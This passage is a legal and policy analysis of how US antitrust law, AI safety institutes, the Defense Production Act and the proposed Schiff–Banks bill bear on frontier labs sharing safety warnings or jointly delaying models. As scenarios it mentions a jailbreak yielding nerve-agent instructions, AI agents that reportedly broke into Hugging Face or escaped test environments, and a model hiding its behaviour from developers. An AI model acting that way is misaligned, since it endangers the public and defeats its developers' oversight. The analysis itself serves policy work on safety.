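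An institute that can test every lab's models can handle urgent warnings better, because it does not need to combine or delay information. Suppose Lab A reports a jailbreak that yields instructions for making a nerve agent. The institute tries the same prompt on Lab B's and Lab C's models, then privately tells each lab whether its own model failed. Lab B can begin a repair the same day without learning who reported the prompt or how any other model performed. The institute needs Lab A's permission to reuse the prompt and access to the other labs' models.

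### CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

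Congress has funded CAISI but does not appear to have passed a law defining its powers. CAISI operates under NIST's general authority to carry out research and help industry develop voluntary standards. A spending package that the House passed in January 2026 allowed CAISI up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) describes them as equivalent to the earlier ones.

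By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do. CAISI therefore has much of the access it would need to try one lab's jailbreak on another lab's model. The announced agreements cover five developers, the minimum for a statistic under the 1996 limits.

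CAISI does not appear to pass findings between labs. NIST says the agreements "support information-sharing", but the only channel it names is a task force of experts from different government agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include testing models and coordinating with other agencies, but not passing warnings between labs. The agreements do not appear to be public, so they may contain terms that would allow CAISI to do this.

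Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to share their classified assessments of models' cyber capabilities with AI developers "as appropriate". An official could read this as permission to tell one lab about a weakness found in another's model. But the order also provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when a lab submits a model, so officials would probably need that lab's consent to share anything traceable to it.

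CAISI's place in the Commerce Department may also discourage labs from reporting failures to it. The department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, joined the talks about restoring access to those models, according to Lau and colleagues. A lab that reports a serious jailbreak to CAISI may reasonably worry about how another part of the department will use the report.

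Fall left in July after three months, and NIST's director has been running CAISI since. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

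CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, the Associated Press found, but it still issues guidance. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. Published methods like this could help with a common release test because each lab could adopt them independently.

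### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science and technology department and has no legal power to demand a model or block a release. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

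The institute already shares general lessons with all labs by publishing them. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried. That finding is useful to every lab without putting any at a disadvantage. But the institute does not appear to share one lab's incident reports with another.

Its access also depends on the labs' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two labs were preparing to withhold new models from it. For Anthropic, this was the second such refusal within a month. If two of six labs drop out, an intermediary can no longer produce any statistic that meets the five-firm minimum, and it cannot check whether a new jailbreak works on the missing models.

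### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order called for. It receives reports of security flaws from different industries, coordinates checks on them, ranks them by urgency and sends information about threats and fixes to those who need it. Of the three bodies, it comes closest to passing one company's discoveries to another.

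Suppose Anthropic's model finds a flaw in server software that Google also uses. Gold Eagle could confirm the flaw and help Google fix it. The 2015 cyber-sharing law would probably protect that exchange from antitrust claims while it is in force. But the nerve-agent jailbreak is outside Gold Eagle's announced purpose, because it does not help anyone break into a computer.

Little public evidence shows how Gold Eagle works in practice. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, but no public record appears to show one frontier lab receiving another's finding through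 the initiative.

Outside experts cited by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises overblown but accepted that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. Avi Gesser, a lawyer quoted in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warned companies against sharing serious vulnerabilities "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. An institute that stored every lab's incident reports would face the same danger.

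### What the institutes can supply, and what a statute would have to add

Under present law, an institute can meet part of the first condition. Its officials can take part in the exchange and keep records showing that the discussion concerned hazards, much as FAA officials do at CAST. But an institute cannot approve labs' agreements, penalise labs or order them to share information, so it is not a sector regulator and its involvement gives a court no basis for finding implied immunity.

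It can do nothing about the second condition. It does not regulate the labs' prices, and publishing comparisons of their models would probably make them compete more on safety.

A government AI safety institute can give labs' reports some confidentiality through contracts and, in the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, but neither would keep a lab's own copy of a report out of a lawsuit.

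Congress could strengthen this arrangement without turning CAISI into a regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected their confidential safety reports since 1976 with FAA funding. Its analysts remove the names, share the lessons and send alerts about urgent dangers. The FAA's own rules generally bar it from using the reports to penalise pilots, except for accidents and crimes.

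A similar statute for AI would need several provisions:

- A defined task. The institute would have clear authority to test one lab's reported flaw on other labs' models, warn the labs affected and publish pooled findings.
- Confidentiality. The institute could not release a lab's report, and neither private plaintiffs nor other agencies could use it against the lab, except in cases such as serious crime. The lab's original records would remain available to courts, as they do under the hospital law.
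- An express exemption. Labs could not face antitrust claims for sending safety information to the institute or receiving it. The exemption would exclude prices, customers and release plans, so that nobody could use the institute as a hub.
- Independence and money. The institute would have a budget large enough to test every major model promptly, and a director whom the White House could not easily remove.

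These provisions would cover the threat report and the pooled incident record. A common release test could keep a smaller lab's model off the market, so the institute or another agency would also need the power to set or approve the test and to hear appeals from labs that failed it. A joint delay would need either a law that authorises the agreement itself or an agency with the power to order the labs to wait.

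## Could the Defense Production Act give AI labs antitrust immunity?

The Defense Production Act could give frontier AI labs a defence against antitrust suits, but only for an agreement that the President initiates and officials approve and supervise. Labs could probably use the Act to keep a shared record of incidents, but probably not to agree on a delay, because past agreements under the Act have increased or redirected supply and the current administration opposes slowing AI down.

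Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the President direct industry towards national defence. Its best-known powers let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and plans of action for implementing them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, says such plans "normally would run afoul of antitrust statutes".

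### How an agreement wins approval

The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action* sets out the procedure:

1. The President finds a threat. He must find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. President Trump made this finding for munitions on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.
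2. An official takes charge. The President can delegate the work only to someone the Senate has confirmed. The Commerce Secretary would qualify, but the head of CAISI does not normally need Senate confirmation.
3. The official consults the antitrust enforcers. This must happen at least ten days before the official consults the companies, and the Attorney General must approve those consultations.
4. The official issues rules. They need the Attorney General's approval, a period for public comment, and publication at least 30 days before they take effect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already has general rules of this kind, which an official in charge of an AI agreement might be able to use.
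5. The companies negotiate in front of officials. The official in charge chairs the meetings, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chair attend. The public gets at least seven days' notice and can send in comments. Outsiders can also attend, unless the subject is one that the law lets agencies discuss in private. Someone must keep a verbatim transcript.
6. Two officials approve the result. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the companies could not achieve it without an agreement.
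7. Officials monitor the agreement. A federal employee attends the companies' meetings, and the companies must keep records that officials can inspect. The Attorney General or the official in charge can change or end the agreement at any time.
8. The agreement expires after five years, unless the same officials renew it.

The official can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the rules later if an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure and the President personally decides that an agreement is necessary. An AI agent shutting down part of the power grid might justify this, but a test result suggesting that a future model could do so would not.

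### What the defence covers

Section 708 provides an affirmative defence, which a company must raise and prove. Under the section's savings clause, nothing else in the Act gives anyone antitrust immunity. The Act exempted some agreements outright until 1975, when Congress replaced that exemption with a defence and added most of the present procedure.

A company that relies on the defence must prove that:

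- the President initiated the agreement
- the company followed section 708, the rules made under it and the agreement's own terms
- the agreement or a plan of action specified the company's conduct or included it within its scope
- the President or the official in charge authorised the agreement and actively supervised it.

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. Unlike a business review letter, it therefore protects a company from suits by customers, competitors and state attorneys general. It fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

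If an approved agreement lets labs share the causes of accidents, and one lab adds the launch date of its next model to a report, the defence probably won't cover that addition. The defence may also fail if a federal employee attends every meeting but nobody in government examines what the labs are doing. Under the rules on state-action immunity, active supervision means reviewing the substance of private decisions, and a court might read the same words in section 708 the same way.

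The defence covers talks to develop an agreement only if the President initiated that agreement. It would not help the labs that subscribers sued in September, because their alleged agreement did not come out of this process. If officials end an approved agreement, the companies lose the defence for anything they do afterwards.

Section 708 does little to keep information confidential. The public can inspect transcripts and records, except for material such as classified information and confidential business information. The section creates no special privilege against a plaintiff's demand for documents, so labs might have to hand over the transcripts in an antitrust case.

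The Defense Production Act does offer some protection from breach-of-contract suits. If a lab broke a promise to deliver a new model to a customer in March, it could defend itself by showing that the main cause was something it did in an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as the law requires.

### How the government has used section 708

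The government has used section 708 mainly to move or make physical goods:

- Tankers. Under the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, American tanker operators plan with the Maritime Administration to carry fuel for the armed forces in a war or other emergency. An early version dates from the Korean War.
- Sealift. The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, approved in January 1997, does the same for cargo lines with American-flagged ships. Members commit a growing share of their capacity as an emergency worsens, and get priority for military cargo in peacetime.
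- Medical supplies. FEMA's agreement with manufacturers and distributors took effect on 17 August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December, and later plans covered other supplies, such as testing kits.
- Nuclear fuel. The Energy Department runs a consortium of companies that covers the supply chain from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. The Justice Department approved its agreements and leads the monitoring, but describes the antitrust defence as "limited".
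- Munitions. Trump's June finding allowed the Pentagon to start work on an agreement with weapons suppliers. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of industrial policy there, said the process would let companies "essentially collude", Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

The Defense Production Act's antitrust protection is narrow. The nuclear consortium's protection, for example, covers fuel supply, so it gives INPO no defence for its inspections and accident reports.

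Approval can be slow even in an emergency. Trump delegated the power for the pandemic on 27 March 2020, and FEMA held a public meeting in May. The agreement took effect just under five months after the delegation, and companies then waited almost four more months for the first plan of action. Cadenazzi had been working towards a munitions agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The President completed the first formal step about nine months later.

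### Is the Act still in force?

Section 708 remains in force and is one of the few provisions of the Act with no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The rest expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed between October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September.

In early September 2026 Trump signed a temporary funding law that also extended the Act's expiring powers, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported. The funding runs out on 11 December, and the extension appears to end the same day. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, a House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031.

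A lapse could still cause trouble for section 708. According to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, nearly all of the Act's definitions would expire, including that of "national defense." An approved agreement would keep its legal basis, but a plaintiff could dispute what "national defense" meant without the definition.

### Does "national defense" include losing control of AI?

The Act's definition of "national defense" covers some cases in which developers lose control of an AI system, but probably not all. The definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it does not mention AI.

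An AI agent that attacked hospitals or the power grid would clearly threaten critical infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are a harder case, because under the Act a computer system is critical only if losing it would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model that hides its behaviour from its developers but has not yet attacked anything is an even harder case.

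Emergency preparedness may offer the labs a better argument. The disaster-relief law cited in the definition covers preparation for natural disasters as well as accidents and disasters that people cause. A record of escaped agents could help the government prepare for a disaster caused by an AI system.

The labs could also cite as a precedent President Biden's October 2023 order, which used another part of the Act to require developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The order covered models that could pose serious risks, for example by evading human control. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no court appears to have decided whether the Act authorized it.

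Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. A court would probably give weight to a President's finding of a threat, but a plaintiff could still argue that the agreement fell outside the Act.

The House bill would add public-health emergencies to the definition, which could help with agreements about models that assist in making biological weapons. It would also create a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI, but this would not give AI developers any antitrust protection.

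### Applying the procedure to a pooled incident record

A shared incident database fits section 708 fairly well. The President could cite the Hugging Face attack in his finding and put the Commerce Secretary in charge. The agreement would commit the six labs to report accidents and near misses, and a plan of action would list what each report must contain and who could read it. CAISI could run the database.

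The main obstacle would be obtaining the Attorney General's finding. If a record with delayed entries and no lab names would serve the purpose, the Attorney General could not approve a more detailed one. The Attorney General might also doubt that the labs need an approved agreement at all, since OpenAI's policy chief has said its safety talks with competitors need no waiver. The labs could answer that antitrust concerns have already limited what they discuss, citing Chris Meserole's testimony about distillation.

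Approval would be most useful for information that the labs could not share without legal risk under ordinary antitrust law. Six labs are too few to keep most statistics anonymous, as the example in the previous section shows. With the defence, a lab could send competitors a report about an escaped agent under its own name soon after the incident. The agreement would still exclude launch dates and prices, unless the labs could show why safety required sharing them.

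The procedure would suit regular reports better than urgent conversations. Labs could file reports electronically under an approved plan. But if their engineers wanted to meet to discuss a pattern, they would have to notify officials in advance, and a federal employee would have to attend. Those requirements could cause too long a delay if the engineers had just discovered a dangerous flaw.

### Applying it to a joint delay

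Getting approval for a joint delay could take longer than the delay itself. If approval took as long as it did for FEMA, the three labs in the fourth test case would each have to wait almost five months on their own before their agreed three-month delay could begin.

The labs would therefore need a standing agreement before the danger appeared. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A plan of action could specify all three. For example, if a model failed a test for helping to build biological weapons, the plan could require every lab with a comparable model to hold it back for up to 90 days, with the Commerce Secretary deciding when the delay starts and ends.

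Even a standing agreement would have to meet two difficult requirements. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, which three labs out of six might not be. The Attorney General must also find that no option less harmful to competition would work, and a common release test that stopped only dangerous models would be an obvious alternative.

The labs would also have to show that section 708 can protect an agreement to supply less. The current wording helps them, because an agreement only has to help provide for the national defence. Until Congress changed the section in 2009, an agreement had to do this by developing preparedness programmes and expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand".

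Use of the Act has also reduced civilian supplies before. During the Korean War, the government used a separate, compulsory power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, according to Lawfare. The sealift agreement similarly lets the armed forces use ships that would otherwise carry commercial cargo.

But in those cases the government gave scarce goods to whoever needed them most, whereas a joint delay could keep a model from everyone. The title of section 708 still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply". A plaintiff could add that the Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes.

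The labs' argument would be stronger if the government used the models during the delay. Under the 90-day early-access agreement that Schnabel and Crane describe, officials could use a new model before its public release to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That looks more like the redirection of supply in the earlier agreements than a delay in which nobody uses the model does.

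The current wording probably allows more than the government has tried, but the first labs to rely on it when agreeing to a delay would take a serious risk. If a court later decided that the President had exceeded his power, they could face treble damages for an agreement that officials had approved. Another section of the Act protects companies from damages when they comply with an order that turns out to be invalid, but it may not help these labs because they would have made the agreement voluntarily.

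### Who wants to use it, and who objects

Some writers on AI safety have suggested using section 708 to protect a coordinated slowdown. No frontier lab appears to have asked for this publicly. Amodei's call for government mediation or antitrust waivers could describe the section 708 procedure, since officials would chair the talks and the labs would receive a defence. He did not mention the Act in that call.

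The labs may not want to depend on the executive branch for immunity. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment to the Act in response to the dispute (Axios, *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026).

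Hegseth's threat concerned the Act's compulsory powers, and nobody can force a lab into a voluntary agreement. But a lab that joined one could lose its antitrust defence whenever the Attorney General or the official in charge ended the agreement. That risk might make the lab hesitate to refuse an unrelated request from the administration. Critics also worry about political favouritism in the Act's use. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on money for projects with Republican support, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

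Smaller AI companies might object that the largest labs would write the agreement. Section 708 gives the smaller companies some protection. Participants must represent their industry, outsiders can comment, and the Attorney General and the FTC must study whether agreements harm small businesses or concentrate economic power. But the section does not give startups the right to join, and officials can hold the most sensitive meetings in private.

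FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who warned about "moat-digging", would have a representative at the talks. The Attorney General must consult him before approving an agreement but does not need his consent.

The President's views matter most, because only he can start the process. His administration has dismissed the labs' request for an exemption, and the head of its Super Intelligence Force has rejected a pause. The administration would have less reason to oppose a pooled incident record, since it is already working on national standards for reporting AI incidents.

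## Could Congress exempt AI safety cooperation directly?

Congress could exempt AI safety cooperation by statute, and it has passed narrower exemptions before. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect labs that warn each other about serious dangers and labs that agree to delay a model. Labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay but would not need its approval. Neither this bill nor a similar amendment to the annual defence bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

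Such an exemption would change the antitrust rule itself, so the labs could cooperate without meeting any of the three conditions. It would not give them a sector regulator, regulated prices or much confidentiality.

### What Congress has protected before

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. It applies the rule of reason to these ventures, and it lowers the damages companies face if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement.

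If customers prove that a joint venture cost them $100 million, the companies would ordinarily owe $300 million plus the customers' legal costs. If the companies had notified the agencies in time, they would owe $100 million plus interest and legal costs. The Act saves them nearly $200 million, but it does not make the venture lawful or stop anyone from suing.

In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that write industry standards through an open process with a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. If such an organisation wrote a common release test, the labs that adopted the test would still risk treble damages.

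The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 went further. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year, and companies feared that these machines would fail on 1 January 2000. The Act exempted conduct, including agreements, whose sole purpose was to correct or avoid such failures or to share information about them. It did not protect agreements to boycott anyone, divide up a market, or fix prices or output, and it covered only conduct before 14 July 2001. Congress could grant a broad exemption because the problem was specific and had a known date, but AI safety has no such date.

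The Schiff–Banks bill is modeled on the 2015 cyber-sharing law. That law lets private companies exchange signs of a cyberattack, defensive measures and help in dealing with the threat, without notifying anyone first. Its exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The law would cover a warning about malicious code that an AI agent planted in a hospital's network. It probably would not cover a warning about the nerve-agent jailbreak, because the jailbreak endangers people rather than a computer system.

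### Whether the 2015 law is still in force

The 2015 law was in force in early December, but Congress does not appear to have renewed it beyond 11 December. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The September funding law set the 11 December expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

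Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would extend the law through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section in the final bill, MeriTalk reported. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

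Another short extension of the 2015 law is possible. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary funding law as seemingly inevitable, and the White House suggested it could run through 31 March. The last temporary funding law also extended the 2015 law, but the next one does not have to.

If the law lapses again, it will still protect exchanges that took place while it was in force, but companies will lose the exemption for new exchanges unless and until Congress restores it.

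A lapse could also create a problem for the Schiff–Banks bill, which takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 law. A court would probably treat those definitions as part of the new statute even after the 2015 law expired. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the definitions into the bill.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers the potential for AI to create six kinds of risk:

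- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health or safety.
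- AI substantially reduces the ability of developers, officials or others responsible for it to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, which creates a substantial risk of one of the other outcomes or benefits one of the four countries.

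Section 3(a)(1) would let labs exchange information or assistance about these risks without notifying anyone, if they acted in good faith and solely to address them. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so one lab could lend another an engineer to help fix a flaw.

Section 3(a)(2) would let labs agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce the covered risks. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice stating the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period, so labs could begin the restriction the same day they send the notice.

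An action still counts as "exclusive" if no more than an insubstantial part of it serves another purpose. A warning about a dangerous flaw should qualify even if the sender hopes for a favour in return, but not if it comes with a discussion of next year's prices.

A lab that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it could send a competitor's incident reports only to its safety engineers, not to the staff who plan new products.

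### Who has to prove what

The exemption would be an affirmative defence. A lab would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill requires.

Proving purpose usually depends on internal emails and testimony, so a judge could seldom dismiss a case at the outset. The lab might have to hand over documents and argue for years before winning. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, the lab would owe nothing if it proved the defence, but could owe $300 million if it failed and the customers won. The research statute would protect the lab better only if it couldn't prove its purpose. Congress could combine the two approaches by limiting a lab's liability to single damages if it gave proper notice but failed to prove that its purpose was exclusive.

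The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block that order if the labs failed to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General showed that the cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Suppose three American labs hold back a model that can find software flaws, and a Chinese lab is about to release an equally capable one. The Attorney General could argue that the delay leaves American companies without the tool they need to repair their systems before the Chinese model is released.

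Only the Attorney General could use this second argument, and only to obtain an order. Customers could not use it to recover damages for a delay that made everyone less safe, as long as the labs proved their purpose.

The Schiff–Banks bill borrows a definition of antitrust law that also includes state antitrust law, to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. A plaintiff might argue that a stricter state law is not "consistent" and so falls outside the exemption. The bill tries to prevent this by treating state and federal laws as consistent to the extent that they do not conflict. Labs could therefore probably use the defence against most state antitrust claims, but not against a customer who sued for breach of contract because a promised model arrived late.

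### Where the text is looser than it looks

The bill states that section 3(a)(1), on sharing information, does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It sets no such limit on section 3(a)(2), on delays and other restrictions. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal" without mentioning that the limit applies only to section 3(a)(1).

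The difference matters little for price-fixing, because an agreement on subscription prices is hard to describe as a limit on the use of AI. It matters more for boycotts and market allocation. An agreement among labs to refuse service to a suspected distiller would limit the use of their models and also boycott a customer. An agreement that only one lab would offer a dangerous biology model to hospitals would limit the model's use and also allocate a market. Section 3(a)(2) could protect both agreements if the labs proved their purpose.

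The drafters may not have applied the full list to section 3(a)(2) because a joint decision to restrict access often resembles a boycott, so the list could take away much of what that section grants. They could still have ruled out market allocation, or allowed a joint refusal of service only if the customer was linked to a named threat.

The bill also leaves out the 2015 law's exclusions for customer lists and plans for future competition. A lab may sometimes need to identify a customer to warn others about distillation, or give a launch date to explain how urgent a danger is. Without those exclusions, the purpose test and the internal controls would be the main protection against labs learning too much about each other's business.

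The bill's confidentiality protections would cover the notices labs send to the Justice Department but not the incident reports they send each other. The notices would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the department could use them only for the injunction procedure. A customer suing over a model's mistake could still demand the incident reports in discovery, and probably the lab's own copy of its notice too.

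Keeping the notices secret could also prevent customers and smaller developers from knowing that the largest labs had agreed to a delay, or how long it would last. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, requires public notice of meetings.

The bill doesn't require a regulator or trusted intermediary to take part, though labs could choose to involve the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI. Nobody would have to attend the labs' meetings, check whether a restriction worked or decide when it should end. The Justice Department could go to court, but its Antitrust Division specialises in competition and would need outside help to judge whether a delay increased the danger.

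### The four test cases under the bill

The nerve-agent jailbreak fits section 3(a)(1) well, because the model could substantially help someone make a chemical weapon. A lab could warn two competitors within the hour. Unlike an agency's guidance, the exemption would give the lab a defence if a customer later sued.

The exemption would cover only part of the pooled incident record. Reports of agents that escaped a test environment would probably qualify, because the developers lost some ability to contain them. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon would also qualify, but one that produced insults would not. The labs could keep a separate record of minor incidents and rely on the rule of reason to protect it.

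For the serious incidents, the bill would remove much of the need to hide names or delay entries. Labs could study a competitor's escaped agent soon after it was reported, which six labs could hardly do with anonymous statistics. But the database would hold detailed records of each lab's failures, and the bill would not keep those records out of a lawsuit over an accident.

The common release test would fall under section 3(a)(2) because it limits when labs can release a model. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons addresses a covered risk, so the labs could give notice and adopt it. A general test of accuracy or reliability would probably fall outside the bill.

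The labs usually defend such a test by saying that it helps customers compare models, and the exemption could also weaken that defence. Under the bill, helping customers compare models is a different purpose from reducing a covered risk, and the labs would have to show that it was an insubstantial part of what they were doing. Labs that planned to use both defences would have to be careful from the start about how they described the test.

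A small lab would have reason to worry about the test, because section 3(a)(2) covers limits on AI in general, not only on the labs' own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing power to other developers. They might agree not to host any model that failed the test, including models from companies that never accepted it. An excluded developer could challenge the cloud providers' purpose in court, but the bill gives it no right to a hearing or an appeal. The hospital law, by contrast, calls for a fair procedure.

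The joint delay benefits most from the bill. Three labs that found a covered danger could send notice and hold back their models for three months, without the months of official meetings that the Defense Production Act would require. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The exemption also doesn't depend on whether a shorter delay, or a test that stopped only the dangerous models, would have been enough.

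The labs would still face legal risk. If an executive had written that the delay would also give the company time to finish its own product, a plaintiff would cite that message to argue that safety was not the exclusive purpose. A broad slowdown would be harder to defend than a delay over a specific flaw. Labs could cite the danger of AI that improves itself, but not a wish to protect jobs.

### How the Latta amendment differs

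Latta proposed an earlier version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers nearly the same risks and also makes the exemption an affirmative defence. Its limit on price-fixing and boycotts likewise applies only to information sharing.

| Feature | Schiff–Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
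| What it protects about a delay | Coordination and agreements | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay |
| Who receives notice | The head of the Antitrust Division | The Attorney General and the FTC |
| How an agency can remove the protection | The Attorney General must satisfy a court, and can then obtain only an order to stop | Either agency can determine that the labs acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive |
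| State antitrust law | Covered unless it conflicts with federal law | Covered if consistent, with no explanation of "consistent" |

The amendment's wording on delays clearly protects three labs that discuss how a delay might work, but a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't protect their promise to carry out the delay. The labs would reply that Congress would have had little reason to require notice of a proposed delay if it meant to protect only the discussion. The July bill settles the question by expressly covering agreements.

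The amendment also gives the agencies much more power. If the FTC determined that labs were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", they would lose the exemption, apparently in private suits as well. The text does not require a hearing first. It also does not specify whether a determination would affect only future conduct or could expose labs to treble damages for an agreement they had already carried out.

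The two agencies' power to withdraw the protection could reassure people who worry about collusion, but it would also make the exemption less useful to a cautious lab. The FTC's leadership might change halfway through a delay, and the standard of unreasonable conduct is close to the rule of reason that the labs wanted to avoid.

### The case for the bill and the doubts about it

Supporters say developers are often the first to detect attempts to copy their models, but legal uncertainty discourages a joint response. Senator Adam Schiff's office cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The office lists Google, several technology associations, the advocacy group Encode AI and Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share information about security threats, among the supporters.

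Schnabel and Crane, whose institute advised the sponsors, argue in Just Security that the burden of proof, internal controls and injunctions make abuse very unlikely. They add that the exemption would help startups, which could use section 3(a)(1) without joining the Frontier Model Forum or paying for a long legal review.

These arguments are most persuasive for information sharing. The sponsors' summary says little about delays, which are the bill's largest departure from the 2015 law. It says companies can share threat information and assistance, but mentions "coordinated action" only when explaining that they must notify the Justice Department. A reader of the summary might not realise that the bill would let labs jointly limit training.

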